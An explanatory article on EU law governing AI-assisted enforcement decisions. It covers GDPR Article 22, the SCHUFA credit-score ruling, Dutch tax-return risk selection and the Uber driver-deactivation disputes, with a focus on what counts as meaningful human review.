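# AI-supported rule enforcement with a human as the final decision-maker

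## Why AI prepares enforcement decisions and which automated decisions the law restricts

AI-supported rule enforcement uses software to detect possible rule violations and prepare sanctions, while a person makes the final decision. Public authorities use it for traffic fines, parking fines and tax checks, and companies use it to suspend drivers and social media accounts. In the European Union, the legality of such a system often depends on what the person actually does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since 2018, restricts serious decisions that software makes alone. The restriction does not apply if a person really makes the decision, even if software did nearly all the preparation.

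Fines for breaking these rules can be large. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €825 million. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the regulator found that automated systems had deactivated drivers' accounts without proper information or adequate human review. Uber said it would appeal. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, ranked the fine as the second-largest ever under European privacy law.

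### One fine, from camera to objection

In an invented example, a city reserves a bus lane for buses, taxis and drivers with a disability permit. A camera above the lane photographs a car and software reads its number plate, which is the observation. The software finds no match for the plate in the register of vehicles allowed to use the lane, so it produces a flag. A flag is an output indicating that someone may have broken a rule, produced before anyone has decided on a sanction. A city employee receives the flag as a file containing the photograph, the time, the place and a proposed fine of €100.

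This employee is the reviewer, who examines the flag and decides whether a sanction follows. Review and decision are formally separate stages, but on screen they may amount to one glance and one click. After approval, software takes the owner's address from the vehicle register and sends the notice. The owner can pay or file an objection, a formal request that the city reconsider its decision before the matter goes to court.

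Suppose the car's owner had moved into the bus lane to let an ambulance through. The photograph shows the grey car but not the ambulance, which had passed four seconds earlier. The flag meets the system's criteria, since the car was in the lane and its plate was not in the register, but the fine would still be wrong. A person could notice the mistake during the review, if the reviewer can call up more than one image, or during an objection, if the owner files one. If the city drops the review, the mistake will be caught only if she objects.

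### Why software does the early stages

The obvious reason to have AI prepare enforcement decisions is volume. Few cities would pay someone to watch a bus lane all day. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, accepted in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, last revised in February 2018) that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical or impossible. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), mentions two other reasons, speed and the saving from employing fewer people. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) gave much the same motives in its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) and warned that these motives can get in the way of real human review.

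Cameras also raise the chance of detection, which matters for deterrence. If a bus lane operates sixteen hours a day and an inspector stands there for one of them, a driver who uses it at a random moment has a one in sixteen chance of meeting the inspector. With a €100 fine, the expected fine per trip is about €6. A camera that catches 95 percent of violations raises it to €95. The city could get the same effect by keeping the inspector and raising the fine to over €1,500, but hardly anyone would consider that reasonable for driving in a bus lane.

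The same volume also produces more errors than people tend to expect. Say 10,000 vehicles pass each day and 100 of them break the rule. The system flags 95 of the violators. It also wrongly flags half a percent of the other 9,900, or about 50 vehicles, because of a misread plate or an outdated register. The reviewer then receives 145 flags, and roughly a third of them are wrong, although the system classifies more than 99 percent of all vehicles correctly. This happens wherever violators are a small minority of those observed. If the reviewer approved every flag, roughly a third of the fines would go to people who had not broken the rule.

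### Why a person stays at the decision

A person can easily spot some of those mistakes. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of an algorithm that treats an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has misplaced a comma. In another of its examples, an algorithm draws the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person has a protected address. In a third, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, while a colleague would quickly see that the employee had a dentist's appointment. In each case, the deciding fact is missing from the data, or the software has no rule for it.

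The AP itself warned that human reviewers bring their own biases and may struggle to weigh many factors at once. The European Banking Federation argued in *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017) that human decisions are often biased and that automation can make decisions fairer and more accurate. This is a reasonable argument against leaving every decision to people, but a weaker one against having a person check the software's output. Such a reviewer can still do harm, for example by believing some drivers' excuses and not others'.

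Accountability is another reason for a human to make the final decision. A fine is an exercise of public power, and somebody should be able to answer for it. A car owner cannot argue with a plate reader, so she needs an official who has looked at the file and can explain why the city fined her.

The last reason is legal convenience. An organisation may want to automate a serious decision but have none of the grounds that the GDPR accepts for doing so. The Article 29 Working Party advised such organisations not to proceed, or to increase human involvement significantly so that the process is no longer fully automated. The GDPR's general duties would then still apply, but its special restriction on fully automated decisions would not. An organisation that adds a reviewer mainly to meet this legal test can save money by choosing one who agrees quickly. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur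 des droits (2025), has raised questions about how substantial human involvement is in administrative decisions that officials describe as only "partially automated".

### From a French law of 1978 to Article 22

The restriction is in Article 22 of the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a privacy think tank, traces its roots to the first French data protection law. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, describes how that law came about. A news report had revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link all the data that the state held on each citizen through a single identifier. The debate that followed led to the law of 1978. The government's draft banned fully automated decisions in courts and public administration. Parliament extended the ban to private companies and, in the courts, also banned software that merely supported a decision.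 The legislators had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States. They conceded that people are fallible too, but they feared a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

The European Commission took up the idea in 1990 as a ban without exceptions, and the European Parliament then added exceptions. Explaining its second draft in 1992, the Commission warned that a machine's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Researchers now call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without sufficient checking. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive required every member state to adopt a rule on automated decisions, and Article 22 of the GDPR later replaced it.

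The Commission's 1992 warning concerned a person who defers to the machine, but the resulting rule covers decisions "based solely" on automated processing. Read literally, it excludes any decision that involves a person, even one who simply defers to the machine. Much of the later argument about Article 22 is an attempt to close that gap.

### Article 22, part by part

Article 22(1) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people a right not to be subject to an automated individual decision, meaning a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) split this definition into three conditions that must all hold: there must be a decision, it must be based solely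 on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect.

The GDPR does not define a decision, and the Court read the word broadly enough to include, in some circumstances, a credit score on which a bank relies. A fine is much more clearly a decision, though one might ask whether a camera fine involves enough judgement about a person to count. The Article 29 Working Party treated speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as automated decision-making, though not necessarily as profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as reliability or behaviour. The fine would involve profiling if the authority tracked someone's driving over time and set the amount by, say, repeat offences. A legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, is somewhat stricter. It requires at least a minimum of evaluation, which excludes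 a door lock that merely compares fingerprints, yet it counts automatically issued fine notices among the decisions that Article 22 covers. These two positions are slightly in tension, but a fine does more than identify someone, because it attributes a violation to them and demands money for it.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status. The Working Party's examples include the cancellation of a contract, the denial of a housing benefit and a refusal of entry at the border. A fine qualifies because it creates a duty to pay. A similarly significant effect is a factual consequence, such as lost income, that is serious enough to be comparable to a change in legal position. The Working Party considered whether a decision can significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the impact lasts, and whether it can lead to exclusion or discrimination.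 It set no sharp threshold and acknowledged that precision is difficult. A driver's loss of access to the app that provides all her work would easily meet any plausible threshold, but a one-hour block on posting comments probably would not.

Paragraph 2 contains three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision to software if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
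- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

The second exception is the relevant one for a public authority. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a possible use of it. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that in Germany, for example, an authority may issue a fully automated administrative act only where the official would have no discretion and no room for assessment. A person must therefore decide questions such as whether a payment would cause undue hardship.

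Companies will more often rely on the contract exception, but its requirement that automation be "necessary" is strict. The Working Party accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones, but held that full automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. An account suspension is harder to defend on this ground than a first sift of applications, since suspensions are presumably rarer and the company already knows the person. Consent is of little use in enforcement, because few people would agree to be fined automatically, and consent under pressure from an employer or an authority is not freely given.

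Under paragraph 3, an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the organisation relies on a statute, the statute itself must provide safeguards, and the CJEU held that these must include the same three rights. This human intervention happens after the automated decision has been made, and only if the recipient asks for it. In the bus lane example, the city's reviewer acts before the fine is issued, so the fine is not an automated individual decision. If a statute allowed the city to send fully automatic fines, a person would look at the case only after the owner of the grey car complained.

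Paragraph 4 limits the use of sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin, religion or political opinions. Even where one of the three exceptions applies, an automated decision may be based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards must be in place in both cases. For example, the city's register includes drivers with disability permits, which reveal something about their health, so a fully automatic decision based on such a permit could fall under paragraph 4.

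### A prohibition, whether or not anyone complains

Paragraph 1 uses the word "right", and lawyers disagreed for years about what that meant. On one reading, software may decide until the affected person objects. The EBF pressed for this reading in November 2017 and opposed a full prohibition. The Article 29 Working Party read the paragraph as a prohibition, arguing that this protects people automatically. It also made the good textual argument that a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed makes little sense if they are allowed generally.

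The CJEU ruled in 2023 that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which can be infringed even if nobody invokes it. This matters greatly for enforcement because most people who receive a €100 fine pay it without knowing whether a person looked at the file, let alone that they might have a right to human review. Under the prohibition, a city is in breach from the first unlawful fine it sends, whereas if recipients had to invoke a right, it could send thousands and answer only for the few whose recipients knew the law.

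### Police and prosecutors have a separate rule

The GDPR does not cover all enforcement. For criminal matters, the EU adopted a parallel law, *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. EU or national law may authorise such decisions only if it provides appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

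Article 11 does not list contract or consent as grounds for allowing automated decisions. In a November 2017 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party explained that consent could never work in this setting because the power imbalance between the authorities and the individual is too great. Its example of a decision that significantly affects someone is refusing to let a passenger board because of an entry on a blacklist. Article 11 also bans outright any profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

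Which of the two laws applies depends on who processes the data and for what purpose. The directive covers "competent authorities", which are public authorities responsible for preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting criminal offences or carrying out criminal penalties, and other bodies that national law gives such powers. It covers them only while they act for those purposes, so the GDPR applies when a police force handles its own payroll. A platform that suspends a driver is also under the GDPR, even if it suspects fraud, because it is enforcing its own terms and holds no public powers. A tax office that corrects a return falls under the GDPR, while its investigators may fall under the directive once they pursue a criminal case. Article 22 of the GDPR governs the bus lane fine if the city imposes it as an administrative charge, but Article 11 of the directive governs if the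 police pursue the same manoeuvre as a criminal offence.

This has limited importance for the reviewer, because the Dutch Data Protection Authority applies the same test to both articles. The test is whether there was meaningful human intervention, which means review by a person who has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome.

### A token human does not count

That test comes from the 2018 version of the Working Party's guidelines (WP251). The guidelines are not law, but they carry weight with regulators. The European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party, endorsed them at its first plenary meeting, according to the board's *Automated decision-making and profiling*.

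The Article 29 Working Party stated that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still based solely on automated processing. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people are involved, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. In the Working Party's view, Article 22 does not apply when a person reviews a software recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding.

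Most actual enforcement falls between these two examples. The guidelines set no minimum time per case and no minimum override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers reject or change. Later guidance is somewhat more specific. Under the UK's earlier version of Article 22, the ICO advised that human involvement should normally come after the system's output and relate to the actual outcome, so typing in the data does not count. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish regulator AEPD, adds independence, means and time to the list of things a reviewer needs. According to the commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, random spot checks are not enough, and neither is merely choosing not to intervene. The commentary treats a high rate of agreement with the software as a sign, but not proof, of rubber-stamping. This seems right,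 since a reviewer who receives nearly perfect flags should approve nearly all of them. De Cooman, a legal scholar, still lists nominal versus effective oversight among the main controversies about Article 22.

In the invented city, an employee who approves 500 flags with one click is plainly a token human, while one who opens the file, finds the ambulance in the video and rejects the fine plainly isn't. The difficult case is an employee who conscientiously opens every file but has only one photograph and instructions to approve whenever the plate is missing from the register. She may catch a misread plate, but she cannot take the ambulance into account. According to the commentary, a reviewer must both have discretion and use it, and hers extends only to checking the plate number.

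## When preparing a decision counts as making it: a credit score and a tax check

The employee in the bus lane example receives a proposed fine, which she can approve or reject. Other software produces only a score, or a reason to look at someone's file, and a person in another department or company decides what to do with it. Whoever runs that software can argue that it only prepares a decision, so Article 22 does not apply. The CJEU rejected this argument in 2023, in a case about credit scores. Dutch lawyers then had to work out what the ruling meant for a tax authority that uses software to choose which returns its staff will check.

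### A refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how likely a consumer is to pay. It calculates a score by placing the consumer in a group of people with comparable characteristics and assuming the consumer will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

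OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether the automated calculation of a credit score is itself an automated individual decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023. The case was its first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

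The Court held that the score was itself a decision. It read "decision" broadly, partly because the GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, so the decision was also based solely on automated processing. The bank employee who later read the score did not change this, because the Court was examining the score, not the refusal.

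The employee's behaviour mattered only for the remaining condition, that the decision have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that the score plays a "determining role" and that calculating it is already a decision with at least a significant effect. The later involvement of a bank employee therefore did not exempt SCHUFA from Article 22.

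### The gap between SCHUFA and the bank

The Court also reasoned that if the score were mere preparation, only the bank's refusal could be a decision. SCHUFA would then need neither an exception nor safeguards for its scoring. OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain the logic either, because that right exists only against an organisation that makes automated decisions. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

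This argument is most convincing when several organisations divide the work, and the Court tied it to a situation with three parties. A tax authority owns its selection software and also sets the tax, so a taxpayer at least knows whom to ask. But the concern about circumvention also applies within a single organisation, since any authority could call the automated stage preparatory and have an employee sign at the end.

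The ruling prohibited SCHUFA's scoring unless one of the exceptions applied. The only national law that might have provided an exception was a provision of the German data protection act, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was enough, because it regulates the use of scores but not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but warned that SCHUFA would automatically breach the prohibition without a valid legal basis. It also held that a national law cannot authorise profiling that violates the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing.

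### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court gave no percentage. If one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refuses 70, the first looks like the bank in the judgment, but the second is hard to classify. A high refusal rate also does not prove that staff merely follow the score, since a third bank might refuse 95 of 100 after studying everyone's payslips and savings. The Court did not say whether the rate alone is decisive or the reasons behind it also matter.

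SCHUFA, which calculates the score, might not know whether its calculation counts as a decision. The same calculation would seem to be a decision when a customer follows the score blindly, but not when a customer treats it as a minor factor.

Fatma Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden University, argued in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (2025) that whether Article 22 applies depends on how the profiling affects the behaviour of the person who receives the score. The CJEU could decide this because it knew that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Where an organisation does not disclose how its staff use a score, neither the affected person nor a judge can easily tell whether the article applies.

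Çapkurt applied the test to the Smart Check, an algorithm that Amsterdam piloted between April and August 2023 to find errors and fraud in welfare applications. It scored 1,582 applications and marked 408, about a quarter, as worth investigating. Employees then went through a checklist of six questions, covering topics such as income, assets and residence status, and decided whether an application should go to an enforcement specialist. Çapkurt thought that this was probably not a decision based solely on profiling, because the employees could decide whether to act on the score. The city still dropped the algorithm because it could not rule out bias with certainty, even though the algorithm had selected applications more effectively than the manual process.

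Regulators have taken up the ruling too. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority pointed out that AI systems often do preparatory work much as credit agencies do, as DataGuidance reported in *Hamburg*. The authority later fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining why its algorithms rejected credit card applications from people with good credit. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) presents the fine as a practical application of SCHUFA and of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU's 2025 ruling on explanations. The case was easier than SCHUFA, however, because the company's own software had rejected the applicants without human oversight. The regulator therefore did not have to decide how strongly anyone drew on a score.

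### Which tax returns get a human check

The ruling alarmed the Dutch government. The State Attorney, the law firm that advises the Dutch state, examined what it meant for the selection of tax returns. According to Çapkurt, the firm concluded in March 2024 that using a profile to select someone for an extra check was probably a decision based solely on profiling, and that it probably affected that person significantly. No Dutch statute specifically authorised such profiling in any sector, so if the State Attorney was right, all risk profiling by Dutch public authorities was unlawful.

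The state secretary for taxation then asked the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) for its opinion. The AP answered on 10 October 2024 in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*. Its conclusion was far more convenient for the government, but the AP had relied on the description it received and had not investigated the tax authority's practice itself.

Software checks every income tax return against a set of selection rules, without human involvement. If no rule applies, it issues a tax assessment, the formal decision that fixes what someone owes. If at least one rule applies, it flags the return, and a reviewer may handle it by hand before the assessment goes out. Suppose a nurse has just bought her first flat and deducts €9,000 in mortgage interest. A rule might flag her return because first-time buyers often make mistakes (an example the AP also uses), before anyone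 has checked whether she made one.

The AP called this profiling, because the software applies a general assumption to an individual to predict whether her return is correct. Whether a selection rule counts as profiling depends on its purpose. Selecting everyone above a certain amount is profiling if the reason is that people above it tend to make errors, but not if the reason is that a different tax rate applies to them, since the rule then only applies the law to an established fact. People whose returns pass without a flag have also been profiled, as "low risk".

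Following SCHUFA, the AP also accepted that flagging a return, or not flagging it, is a decision under Article 22. This sounds odd in Dutch because Dutch administrative law uses the same word, *besluit*, in a much narrower sense. The AP suggested that "choice" or "act" would have been a better term. On this reading, almost any output with consequences for an individual is a decision, so whether Article 22 applies depends almost entirely on how serious those consequences are.

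### When a check becomes serious

A flag does not change the nurse's legal position. She may have to answer questions, send in documents and wait longer for her assessment. The AP did not consider any of this significant, separately or together. It took the same view of checking the whole return instead of only the mortgage interest, and even of a full audit of a self-employed person's books. A higher chance of the tax authority finding an error is not significant in itself either, because everyone who files a return has to expect a check.

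The point about audits is debatable. A full audit can take up days of a small business's time even if its books are perfect, and the business had no say in the rule used to select it. The AP did accept that a substantially higher risk of corrections and investigations can become significant if the same people repeatedly face it. An unannounced home visit based solely on an automated selection would also differ from a normal check.

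The AP was stricter about consequences that outlast the check. If the tax authority automatically stored the nurse's risk label for other uses, or shared it with other authorities, that would soon count as a significant effect. The label could affect other decisions about her even though nobody had examined whether it was deserved. Article 22 prohibits this unless a specific statute provides safeguards. The AP said it had seen no evidence or allegation that the tax authority did this with these returns.

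A label can also do harm without being shared outside the organisation, if a flag in one year leads to a flag in the next. In *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a later letter, the AP cited a case from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The software had flagged a woman's return because the tax authority had corrected an earlier one and because her deductions for care and transport were high for her income. Someone with a chronic illness and a low income could easily meet such criteria year after year.

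### A human between the decision and its consequences

Suppose a reviewer now opens the nurse's file, checks the mortgage interest against the bank's figures and reduces the deduction to €8,200. The assessment has a legal effect, but the AP placed such assessments outside Article 22 because a person had checked whether the assumption about first-time buyers was true of the taxpayer. If the reviewer also finds a mistake unrelated to the flat, that correction is based on the facts, not the profile.

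The Dutch term for human intervention, *menselijke tussenkomst*, contains the word for "between", and the AP took it literally when it described this reviewer's position. In its view, the software makes a fully automated decision when it flags the return, and the reviewer then stands between that decision and its consequences. If a person had already helped choose the return, the decision would not have been fully automated.

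This distinction changes what one has to investigate. The definition of a decision is so broad that software nearly always makes one, so the useful question is whether a person determined what happened next. In OQ's case, a bank employee also came between the automated decision and its consequences, but a low score determined the outcome in almost all cases.

In the 2025 annexes, the AP explained that a person's assessment, not the computer's, must determine the consequences. It rejected the reading, which its wording invites, that any profiling is fine as long as a human is involved at some point afterwards. The tax authority prefers the term "meaningful human contribution" to the decision, which is arguably clearer because "human intervention" is also the name of the right that people have after a fully automated decision.

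### Assessments that nobody checks

If no rule flags the nurse's return, software issues the assessment and nobody looks at it. The assessment creates a debt, so it has a legal effect and Article 22 applies. The tax authority therefore needs an exception in national law. Article 40 of the Dutch act that implements the GDPR provides one by allowing public authorities to automate decisions, unless the decisions are based on profiling.

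The legislature had in mind decisions where a human would add nothing because the law leaves little room for judgement. Its examples were child benefit and the adjustment of student finance after a parent's income changes. Çapkurt also mentions traffic fines. The legislature excluded profiling because it can disadvantage people for a group's negative traits even when they do not have those traits.

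The AP reasoned that this exclusion does not rule out the automated assessment, even though the software has profiled every return, including those it did not flag. It treated the choice not to flag a return and the assessment as separate decisions. The choice not to flag is based on profiling but has no significant effect. The assessment has a legal effect, but the profile does not influence the amount, which comes from figures that the taxpayer, her employer or her bank supplied. Neither decision combines profiling with a serious effect, so Article 40 can cover the assessment. This argument works only because the software accepts the nurse's figures. If it cut her deduction to whatever first-time buyers are usually entitled to, the profile would determine her tax and Article 40 would no longer cover the assessment.

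The GDPR requires a law that allows automated decisions to contain safeguards, but the second paragraph of Article 40 leaves the safeguards to the authority that makes the decisions. The AP considered this paragraph invalid under EU law, because the law should bind the authority, not let it set its own limits. Other legislation must therefore provide the safeguards. The General Administrative Law Act can often do this, since it requires authorities to gather the relevant facts, give reasons and allow people to challenge a decision. The AP found this sufficient for the tax assessments, provided the authority tells people in the assessment that it used risk selection.

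These general duties also affect how an authority must build its software. Under the General Administrative Law Act, an authority may set a financial obligation without first hearing the person only if an objection can later undo all the harm. The AP concluded that the software must set aside surprising or relatively large bills that could force someone into irreversible steps, such as, hypothetically, selling a car to pay on time. It also wanted software to detect taxpayers' mistakes that cost them money, as well as those that cost the state money.

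### Five conditions, and Çapkurt's objections

The AP did not limit itself to income tax. It held that any public authority may use automated risk selection without a specific statute if it meets five conditions:

- it has investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it;
- it checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway;
- the selection has consequences for someone only after meaningful human intervention;
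- the selection does not automatically have other significant effects; and
- the person can find out about the selection.

The AP also excluded selection rules whose criteria nobody can properly test, such as the weights in a neural network. Someone who suspected discrimination would otherwise have no way to prove it in court. The government adopted the AP's conclusion in full in December 2024.

Çapkurt objected that most of the list has no bearing on whether Article 22 applies. An authority must prevent discrimination and be open about profiling, but a fully automated decision remains fully automated however carefully the authority has studied its risks. She is right, because the conditions on discrimination and openness describe how to use risk selection properly. Only those on human intervention and other significant effects help to decide whether the prohibition applies.

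The AP had written that a decision is still fully automated if a computer in effect decides on a home visit and the official does not know precisely how the selection rule works. Çapkurt criticised this too, arguing that Article 22 sets no requirements for what the official knows and is meant to prevent a home visit that rests on a single factor, the score. This objection seems only partly convincing. An official can understand an algorithm and still follow it blindly, so knowledge is not enough. But it is hard to check whether an assumption is true of the nurse without knowing what the assumption was. The AP has since relaxed its wording, and the 2025 annexes require the employee to understand the selection only in broad outline.

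Çapkurt also disagreed that a higher chance of discovery is harmless. She argued that if a profiling algorithm alone determines whom an authority investigates, the decision to investigate is probably based solely on profiling. The AP could accept this and still reply that an ordinary check is not serious enough for Article 22 to apply. They disagree about how serious it is to be investigated, and the State Attorney had taken a view much closer to Çapkurt's. The CJEU has not settled the point, because its case concerned a refused loan, which is obviously worse than a letter with questions.

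Her other main objection does not depend on Article 22 at all. Profiling interferes with private life, which the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protect, and an interference needs a basis in law. The greater the interference, the more precise the law must be. Çapkurt pointed to two Dutch rulings:

- In 2017, the Supreme Court held that tax inspectors had no sufficiently precise legal basis for using police photographs of number plates, taken across the country over a year, to check drivers' mileage records.
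- In 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud risks, partly because it did not state which facts justified calling someone a higher risk.

So even if Article 22 requires no specific statute for risk selection, the right to private life may require one. The distinction also matters to someone contesting a fine or a tax correction. Çapkurt explained that Dutch courts usually exclude evidence that an authority obtained in breach of fundamental rights, but do not automatically exclude evidence obtained in breach of the GDPR.

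### The government's reply

Her article led to questions in parliament, which state secretaries Van Marum and Struycken (2025) answered on 1 July 2025 in *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)*. They admitted that the standards for risk selection were not yet settled. They also found it understandable that the five conditions do not entirely match Article 22, since the AP had written them for situations outside the prohibition. They thereby conceded much of Çapkurt's first objection but left the conditions in place.

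The state secretaries saw no conflict with SCHUFA. They noted that the CJEU had not ruled on national laws that create exceptions. This is only partly right, because the Court left the German provision to the judges in Wiesbaden but did set out the safeguards such a law must contain. The state secretaries agreed that interference with private life needs a clear and foreseeable law, and added that the statute that gives an authority its task also provides the basis for processing data. Çapkurt had questioned whether such a general statute is precise enough for profiling, and they did not really answer this.

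Van Marum and Struycken also wrote that, as far as they knew, authorities used risk selection only to judge whether to take action, and that consequences followed only after meaningful human intervention. They agreed that without transparency, people cannot establish what role risk selection played. Yet they declined to publish a government-wide list of profiling algorithms, on the grounds that tools that meet the AP's conditions do not fall under the prohibition. This reasoning is circular, since a list would have been a good start toward finding out which tools meet the conditions.

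### More than a hundred selection tools

The AP had meanwhile asked the tax authority for the facts, and the answers did not reassure it. On 8 August 2025, in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the AP urgently requested a plan for testing all the authority's selection tools against the law. The letter's annexes show that the authority could document little about these tools. It was using more than 100, the oldest dating from 1994 or 1995. For more than half, the selection criteria rested on general experience or nobody had recorded where they came from. Fewer than 10 percent had criteria based on statistical analysis. More than 20 percent used protected characteristics such as age, sex or nationality, which can be legitimate where, for example, a tax rule contains an age limit.

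The tax authority reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools. It reported none for almost 15 percent and did not know for a few. Those tools were not necessarily unlawful, because a selection without significant effects needs no human reviewer. But the tax authority had supplied these answers in April, more than two months before the state secretaries reassured parliament. The AP also wanted to know whether the existing human intervention was meaningful. Fewer than one tool in ten was part of a process for which the tax authority had carried out a data protection impact assessment, so there was often little documentation to consult.

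The finance ministry agreed to the request. Its internal note, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), acknowledged the AP's finding that the available information did not show whether the tax authority complied with Article 22. The AP received the plan on time, on 1 December 2025, and called it a solid basis in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026). The tax authority aimed to finish testing the riskiest tools by 31 December 2026 and then repair any defects. The AP warned that delays could lead to heavier enforcement measures.

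The interior ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) reports more favourable findings from a study of other public services. The organisations said that an employee always handles a selected file before any decision with legal effects, and that they do not store or share the selections. They also said that their decisions do not mention that risk selection played a part, contrary to the AP's condition on openness. The ministry cautioned that the study was too limited to generalise from, and the researchers suspected that organisations did not recognise all their risk selection tools as such. The ministry also announced research into when a specific legal basis would add protection after all, so Çapkurt's question is still open.

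### What happens if nobody intervenes?

This question explains why the CJEU and the AP reached different results, although neither uses it as a formal test. "Nobody intervenes" here means that everyone who handles the software's output lets the usual result follow. In OQ's case, a low score usually led to a refusal. A bank employee may have had to send the letter, but she could do so without forming any opinion about OQ.

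If the software flags the nurse's return and nobody intervenes, the return waits in a queue. The flag contains no finding and no amount, so a careless reviewer has no correction to approve. Someone has to look at the mortgage interest and reach a conclusion before her tax can differ from what she declared. If the software does not flag the return, she receives an assessment that nobody has checked, but it follows the figures that she and others supplied. The answer changes if the tax authority keeps the risk label and reuses it, because her return then goes back into the queue next year, and perhaps the year after, although nobody has concluded that she did anything wrong.

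The flag in the bus lane example is closer to the credit score than to the tax check, because the reviewer can send the proposed fine without having an opinion about the driver.

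## Uber's driver suspensions: disputes over whether a human decided

When Uber's software flagged a driver for suspected fraud, it blocked the account before a person had reviewed the case, and the driver could earn nothing through the app until the block ended. For permanent closures, Uber had employees who examined the suspected fraud first. Courts in Amsterdam and the AP have had to establish whether people really made these decisions and whether they were involved early enough.

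### From a fraud signal to a closed account

Uber's fraud software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to drivers' behaviour, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the main court case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Sterling (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of what raised suspicion: taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Both involve a guess about the driver's motive. For example, a driver might cross a river by the second-nearest bridge, adding €6 to the fare, because the police had closed the nearest one for twenty minutes. The software would have data on the route and the price, but not on the closure.

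A flag could lead to a temporary block. WageIndicator's *March 2021* records Uber's statement that the flag also went to an operational risk team in Kraków, where two employees had to agree before Uber permanently closed an account. Under internal protocols, they had to consider facts besides the software's output to confirm or rule out fraud. As described, this review is better than the one in the bus lane example, since two people must agree and both must look beyond the flag.

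Drivers could also lose their accounts over low ratings. Uber averaged the ratings passengers gave each driver. The AP later found that software blocked drivers with low averages temporarily, and permanently if their ratings stayed low. Uber disputes this. A passenger who gives two stars for a dirty back seat is judging one ride, not deciding whether the driver should keep his account, and may not know that the rating could contribute to his losing it.

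Uber's privacy notice at the time listed deactivating fraudulent users as an example of its automated decision-making. Uber argued in court that its staff had made these decisions.

### In 2021, nobody disputed the human review

Four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European head office, after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber had told each of them that its decision was final and had given three of them no details of the allegations. The drivers challenged the closures and asked how the software had reached its conclusions.

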